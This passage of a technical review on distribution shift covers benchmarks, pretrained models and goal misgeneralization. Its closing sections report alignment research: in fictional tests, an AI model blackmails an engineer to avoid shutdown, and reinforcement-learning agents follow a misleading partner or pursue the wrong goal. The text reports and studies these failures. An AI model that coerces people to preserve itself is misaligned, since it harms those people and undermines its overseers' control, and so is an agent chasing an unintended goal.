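The last term differs between classifiers, but it is tiny when there are many inputs, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any given θ. Dropping it leaves a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

This theory also predicts that the line will weaken if the shift changes how the inputs vary together. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the original images.

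The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift has nothing to do with what the classifiers learned. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knew the classifiers could choose a direction for which their accuracies no longer fall on the line. A change in an unstable feature could have the same effect without an adversary. The quarry dust, for example, affected the input that the cough rule relied on.

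### Does a line mean that unstable features are rare?

If models scored higher on the test by relying on unstable features, the highest-scoring models should do worse elsewhere, and the line relating test accuracy to accuracy elsewhere should slope downwards. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) reported no such trade-off in a large study of image models, according to Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Some researchers therefore take rising lines as evidence that harmful unstable features are rare in practice.

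Colored MNIST shows a gap in that reasoning. Suppose the models in a group differ only in how often they fail to recognise anything and guess. When they don't guess, they all follow colour on 20% of images and shape on the rest. A model that never guesses scores 77% in training and 62% in the test environment, while one that guesses half the time scores 63.5% and 56%. Across the group, accuracy in the test environment rises linearly with training accuracy, but a model that ignored colour would score 75% in the test environment.

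A rising line therefore shows that the differences in accuracy between models come mostly from learned patterns that also work elsewhere. The models could still all rely on a pattern that fails elsewhere, which could be one reason why they are less accurate there than on the test set.

### The case against the benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the original and shifted data rises together in many benchmarks because the test data leave out the harmful changes. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the concern with a network trained to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the positive X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the network learned to use it. Testing at a second hospital might not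 reveal the problem if those patients had also been treated already, but testing on untreated patients would.

They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every association in the training data still does well on the new data. An earlier workshop paper from the group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for a benchmark to be useful, the non-causal associations must reverse in deployment, or their signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

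A version of the Gaussian model with two inputs shows how weak is weak enough. Each input averages 1 for one label and −1 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The first input is stable. In deployment, the second input's averages become m and −m. A classifier that gives the stable input a weight of 1 and the unstable input a weight of w has accuracy

training: Φ((1 + w) / √(1 + w²))

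deployment: Φ((1 + mw) / √(1 + w²)).

| Weight on the unstable input | Training | Deployment, m = 0.8 | Deployment, m = 0 | Deployment, m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 63.8% |

ERM would give w = 1. In deployment, that classifier does worse than one that leaves out the unstable input whenever m is below 0.41. Losing about 60% of the association's strength is therefore enough, even if the association does not reverse. If the averages stay the same, the classifier also does worse once the noise in the unstable input exceeds 1.73 times its training level.

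When m is 0.8, the two accuracies rise together, and when m is 0 or −0.5, one rises as the other falls. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues likewise argue that a shift which exposes reliance on unstable features removes the upward linear trend between the two accuracies, so a benchmark that clearly shows this trend is unsuitable for testing robustness to such shifts. They audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed the trend. This could help explain why specialised methods hardly improved on ordinary training in the tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

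The argument depends on comparing models that rely on the unstable feature to different degrees. The Colored MNIST test exposes reliance on colour, but if all the models rely on it equally, their accuracies still form a rising line. The absence of a rising line doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant inputs can be enough to make the correlation negative.

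A set of benchmarks can be a poor test of robustness and still be representative of the shifts that models meet in practice. If most real shifts resemble the ones in these benchmarks, ordinary test accuracy is a good guide to most deployments, and the optimistic reading of the lines is roughly right. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) requires ordinary training to fail on a benchmark for unstable features. That makes sense for comparing remedies, but benchmarks chosen this way can't show how often ordinary training fails in deployment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which at least no benchmark designer invented.

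### Comparing more varied models

Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed downward slopes because they compared too narrow a range of models. They retrained only the last layer of ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly all ten networks, longer training produced a downward slope, with accuracy at the new hospital falling as in-distribution accuracy rose, although the in-distribution differences were small.

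To cover a wider range, they also trained 24 last layers at a time with an added penalty for relying on the same features. The penalty adds up how similarly each pair of layers responds to changes in the features. Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital clearly fell as test accuracy rose, though in some networks it rose first. The two-input example also has a peak when m = 0.3. Deployment accuracy rises from 84.1% to 85.2% as w goes from 0 to 0.3, then falls to 82.1% at w = 1.

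The slope disappeared when they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot. The points then formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracies but very different accuracies at the new hospital, as in the study by Wenzel and colleagues. Some studies discard every model whose in-distribution accuracy is below the best available. Teney and colleagues point out that these studies cannot find a model that is somewhat less accurate on the test set but more accurate elsewhere.

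They found downward slopes, to differing extents, on four of five further datasets, this time without the added penalty. One was Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. In the two clearest cases, stopping training when in-distribution accuracy was highest meant missing the highest accuracy on the new data.

These results show that the trade-off occurs in commonly used data. They are weaker evidence of how often it matters, and Teney and colleagues accept that its frequency is hard to estimate. The clearest slope on Camelyon17 came from models that an unusual training method had deliberately made different from one another, and few people would deploy most of them.

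Teney and colleagues also propose an informal ordering by the size of the shift. Under mild shifts, accuracy on the new data rises with test accuracy. Under larger shifts, underspecification can leave little relation between the two, or training can favour features that mislead in deployment, so that models with higher test accuracy do worse there. Under the most severe shifts, nothing the models learned is useful on the new data, and they all do badly.

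Some researchers recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions instead of one. But scores on two out-of-distribution test sets may agree simply because both follow in-distribution accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for this in language models by removing the part of each out-of-distribution score that in-distribution performance predicts, then correlating what is left.

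### Searching for subsets where better models do worse

An average over all the new data may also hide groups of examples on which the trend runs the other way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such groups with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training distribution and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
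2. Record whether each model classifies each out-of-distribution example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S and give every example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σ s_j)².

5. Measure the correlation on the selected examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

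The first term in step 4 favours examples on which better models do worse, and the second keeps the subset near the chosen size. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between versions of the search and 20% for the final measurement.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

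| New data | Models trained | Correlation, all examples | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS photographs | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
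| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita wildlife | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray models learned from four collections to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from images with none, and the new images came from a fifth collection. The paper's plot of this result shows slightly different figures, 0.86 for all the new images and −0.60 for the subset. With either set of figures, models that did better on X-rays from the original four collections tended to do worse on the subset, which contains about three-quarters of the new images.

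Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays, but the rank correlation on the subset is positive for the PACS sketches and Camelyon17's fifth hospital. A few extreme models probably produced the negative figures in those two cases.

### Would a search always find such a subset?

The correlation stayed strongly negative among the held-out models for many subset sizes. This is the best answer to the objection that a search through 71,433 X-rays might find a subset with almost any property. If weaker models had got certain images right by luck, the pattern would be unlikely to recur in other models, and the correlation among them would be near zero. For the X-rays, the researchers also searched with some families of network and tested on others, which changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusion.

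But the held-out models were tested on the same images that the search had selected. The search produced a list of images but no rule for recognising similar ones, so it is unknown whether a new set of X-rays from the same hospital would contain as large a group of such images.

Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, close to the figure for the full set, so the size of the subset was not the cause. But these subsets were chosen without a search, so they do not show what a search would find in data without any unstable feature.

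The researchers also selected the images that models most often misclassified, to check that OODSelect was not just finding difficult or mislabelled cases. They describe the correlations on these images as near zero. Many of those for the smaller subsets are exactly 0.00, as one would expect if every model failed on every image, leaving no variation to correlate. In some larger subsets, the hardest images also gave negative correlations, such as −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays. The check therefore does not fully rule out difficulty as an explanation.

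Wrong labels are a particular concern, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. But a test of vision-language models, which learn from images with accompanying text, suggests that wrong labels are not the whole explanation. The researchers did not train these models on the task. Wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the better models here too, yet the models' accuracies on the selected X-rays had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracies on the original data. The researchers warn against treating this correlation as evidence of robustness, since both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both familiar.

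The figure of 77% may also far overstate the share of X-rays on which better models do worse, because OODSelect doesn't exclude images that every model classifies correctly. For example, if better models do worse on 10,000 images and every model classifies another 45,000 correctly, the combined 55,000 images have the same negative correlation as the 10,000 alone, because the additional images raise every model's accuracy in the same way. (On the probit scale the correlation changes slightly.) The correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the better models lose.

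The contents of the subsets give some support to the idea that unstable features are responsible, though they don't identify which feature caused the models' errors. In the wildlife data, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones were more like the training pictures, with bobcats centred in daylight. Among the X-rays, one category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) was more common in the subset, at 68% compared with 61% overall, and the presence of medical devices also differed. The share of images with no finding was almost the same, so the search had not simply picked out one label.

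Running the same search on fresh images from the training distribution would be a useful comparison. It might well find an inverse subset there too, so the subset's size would matter more than its existence. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour points to the wrong label in 15% of images in the training distribution and 90% of those in the test environment. If the X-ray search found equally large inverse subsets in the training distribution and in the new data, the shift between hospitals would be a poor explanation for them.

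## Have large pretrained models removed the problem?

A pretrained model learns from a very large and varied dataset, such as captioned pictures from the web, before being adapted to a particular task. If the dataset is broad enough, it includes many inputs that would be new to a model trained only on the task's own data. For example, a classifier pretrained on millions of drawings is less likely to fail on a cartoon of a dog.

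Broad pretraining can't supply a variable that is missing from the input. Write φ(X) for the features that a pretrained model computes from X. In the drug trial, where an untested strain decided whether the drug helped, the only input was whether the patient received the drug. However large the model, φ(X) has one value for treated patients and one for the others, so it carries no information about the strain. More generally, if φ gives different inputs different features, then in every environment

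P(Y | φ(X) = φ(x)) = P(Y | X = x),

so any Y|X shift in the inputs is also present in the features. Features that left out an unstable cue, such as the colour in Colored MNIST, could reduce the shift. But pretrained features often keep such cues, as when a simple classifier could identify the medical centre from the features of large pathology models.

A changed rule causes a similar problem. A language model's training data may include both the old and the new definition of sepsis, but the model can't determine which one a hospital uses unless someone specifies it.

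### Photographs, sketches and captions

The best-known gains in robustness came from CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures with their accompanying text. It can classify a new picture by choosing the description that fits best, without training on the task's labels. The team compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet's own test photographs.

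| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2, the repeat of the collection | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs that an earlier ResNet got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row overstates CLIP's advantage, because the images were chosen to be hard for a network similar to ResNet-101. The other gains are still very large, except on ImageNetV2, whose images are the most similar to ImageNet's.

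Radford and colleagues also trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. The classifier apparently learned patterns useful mainly within ImageNet.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including the amount and variety of its training data, its use of captions and its training objective. Fang and colleagues tested which of these differences explained its greater robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). In one experiment, they trained a model in CLIP's manner on about 460,000 ImageNet photographs paired with their original web captions. It was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, so captions alone did not explain CLIP's robustness. Fang and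 colleagues concluded that the main cause was the diversity of the training images.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2024) supports this view. The researchers trained CLIP models on web images restricted to certain styles. They found that much of CLIP's success with sketches and other renditions came from having seen similar images in training, so many of these test images were not really out of distribution for CLIP.

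The collection also has to cover the right kind of image. In Koyun's tests on tumour patches from new hospitals, CLIP did worst of the eight pretrained models, and Virchow2, which was trained on pathology slides, did best.

### Census records written as sentences

Tables are a harder test, because Y|X shifts seem to be common in them. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a language model's general knowledge could help. It used the three census tasks from WhyShift and 51 areas (the 50 states and one more). For each task, every area served as the training area for each of the other 50, which gave 7,650 shifts in total.

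The researchers turned each person's record into text by writing "The [feature name] is [value]" for every column. A pretrained language model converted the text into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and a small neural network was trained to predict the label from these. The researchers then tested the network in another state, with and without further training on 32 labelled people from that state. The table shows how often the embedding method came first, counting only shifts where the best method led the second-best by more than one point.

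| Task | No further training | Further training on 32 people |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved home | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

The few labels helped most where the link between inputs and labels (Y|X) had changed most. On the insurance task, they raised the F1 score by 5.4 points on average in the 500 pairs with the largest Y|X shifts, compared with 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs.

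The first column overstates what the embeddings can do without deployment labels, because the researchers used 32 labelled people from the deployment state to choose the settings for every method. With 64 labels, using half to choose settings and half for further training worked clearly better on two tasks than using them all to choose settings, but made little difference to income predictions.

The embeddings may make a good rule easier to learn and adjust. This is more plausible than Zeng and colleagues' conjecture that embeddings make the link between inputs and labels more similar across states. That conjecture is doubtful because the text contains every recorded value, so people with different records should get different embeddings and the equation above applies.

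Adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy gave mixed results. Each network was trained on a single state, so every person in its training data had the same description. The data contained no examples of how a different description should change the predictions.

A few labels can be enough when they are only needed for choosing between simple rules. In the drug trial, the original rule is right for 36% of patients in the later wave, and the reversed rule is right for 64%. With 32 labelled patients from that wave, the reversed rule would score higher than the original more than nine times out of ten. The labels would show that the old rule no longer worked, though they wouldn't reveal the strain.

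### Models that learn from artificial tables

TabPFN is a model for tables, pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. Each dataset contains labelled rows and rows whose labels the model must predict. Given a real table, TabPFN takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. In the usual version, both sets of rows in each artificial dataset come from the same distribution, so the model learns to predict as if there were no shift.

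*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) changed the artificial data. Each dataset came from a random causal graph in which the strength of some arrows changed over time. A second random graph controlled these changes, so several arrows could drift together. After training on about 30 million such datasets, the model could use the dates of the labelled rows to predict how a trend might continue.

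The table compares it with the best result among the other methods on each measure, all on data from later periods.

| | Eight artificial datasets: best other | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Ten real datasets: best other | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

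On the real data, the model gave more accurate and better-calibrated predictions but ranked cases no better. This suggests it mainly adjusted the overall level of its probabilities, much as a correction for label shift would. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real shifts are often more complex than those in their artificial data. A model that continues trends also could not predict a sudden change, such as the new search suggestions that may have caused errors in Google Flu Trends.

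A later test was less favourable. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, ran Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 shifted datasets, and it lowered performance on the new data by an average of 1.4 percentage points. On the datasets where the shift was harmful, the average drop was 2.2 points, and every one of those shifts remained harmful. However, half of the 14 datasets consist of features taken from images or text, and the model was designed for gradual changes over time. The result shows that the model's training does not carry over to shifts in general, but it is weaker evidence about the shifts the model was built for.

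Newer tabular models have not closed the gap either. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares two versions of TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, with figures averaged over the three states.

| | Same state: average accuracy | Same state: worst group | New state: average accuracy | New state: worst group |
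|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 79.6% | 66.8% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 79.8% | 67.1% | 78.3% | 64.3% |

The newer version is better by at most 0.3 points. Moving to a new state lowers its accuracy by only 1.5 points on average, far less than the gap of almost 13 points between its average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst group within the same state. The paper's own adaptation method raised the worst group's accuracy in a new state to 68.3% on average, but lowered it by 5.4 points in the move from Massachusetts to Michigan.

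Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine recent models on predicting loan repayment, voter turnout and high levels of lead in children's blood. They report that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the shifted data. They also state that every model got worse on every dataset, which seems too strong because one of their plots includes a few small improvements. They did not test older methods for comparison, so the results don't show whether pretraining made the drop in AUC smaller.

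Since such models can fail without any visible sign, Nguyen and colleagues developed an alarm that needs no labels from deployment. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on some familiar labelled rows while changing its earlier predictions on a new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar data, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled rows stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the model's predictions there can change with less effect on the labelled rows, so an unusually low error on those rows sets off the alarm.

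The alarm matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts in the 14 datasets. The theorem behind it covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The alarm also can detect a shift only if the inputs change, so it would miss a shift like the one in the drug trial.

### A wrong hint in the prompt

Language models can also rely on cues that are only sometimes reliable. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave models problems in arithmetic, mathematics and logic, then added a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They kept the model's written reasoning the same, so any change in its final answer had to come from the hint.

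The hint reduced GPT-4's accuracy on addition from 99.8% to 82.6%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason at length before answering, fell only from 99.6% to 97.8%. The hint made no significant difference on the other five tasks given to each model.

The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with random steps. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed on addition, at 99.4%, but fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication. So for addition, the user's suggestion affected GPT-4's answers more than its own written reasoning did.

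Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solving problems with checkable answers. Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-R1 can't establish this, because the two models differ in many other ways, but the researchers found the same benefit when they compared training methods and followed models during training. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's models would respond. The experiment also doesn't show how GPT-4 came to rely on such hints. It may have learned to do so from ordinary text, where a suggested answer is often right.

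### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a correct reward is much like a correct label. An agent can earn that reward throughout training and still learn to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) studies this problem.

The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

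In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal was right. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just a few per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often.

CoinRun resembles a covariate shift, because the coin is usually visible when it matters and the right response to it has not changed. The agent had just never seen coins in other places, which explains why more varied training helped, as it did for CLIP. If the coin had been invisible, the agent could not have learned to find it directly, even with more varied levels.

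Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it kept losing points. In another, a language model had seen examples of asking for the unknown values in a sum before solving it. Given a sum with no unknown values, it still asked an unnecessary question.

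Success under one kind of change does not guarantee success under another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the starting situation (such as moving the coin), in what the agent observes, in how its chosen actions are carried out, in how the world responds and in the reward. In the paper's experiments and in published benchmarks, the ranking of training methods depended on which of these had changed, and no method was best throughout.

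### Training a model to behave well

Companies that build language models also use alignment training, which teaches the models to act as intended, for instance by refusing to deceive or harm people. This training can also work in familiar situations and fail in new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model.

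Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it could achieve a goal by doing something wrong. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of examples. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

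| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

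In the last set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the examples are much less like the tests. But the model trained on them did as well on the tests as the one trained on 28 times as much test-like material. It also misbehaved least overall on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits, so a low misbehaviour score on the original tests would have given a false impression of the model's behaviour elsewhere.

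The reasons in the answers seem to matter, since adding them to test-like situations reduced misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%. But they may not be the only cause of the wider improvement. Misbehaviour on the tests was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles. That step could have improved the advice in several ways, so the experiment does not separate the effect of better reasons from the effect of better answers in general.

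Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in the alignment training, which was mostly ordinary conversations, whereas in the tests the model used software tools and acted on its own. They suggest that it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the written principles, together with stories of AI behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Broad pretraining gave CLIP useful knowledge about unfamiliar inputs, but here it may have taught the model to misbehave.

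Large pretrained models have not removed the problem. Writing on behalf of another Anthropic team, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from people who work with the models, not the result of a controlled comparison.

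Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also found evidence of wider success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Each method targeted one known problem, which is a narrower aim than making a model behave well in situations nobody has thought to test. Each method also trained against several benchmarks at once, which may have made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of a single test.
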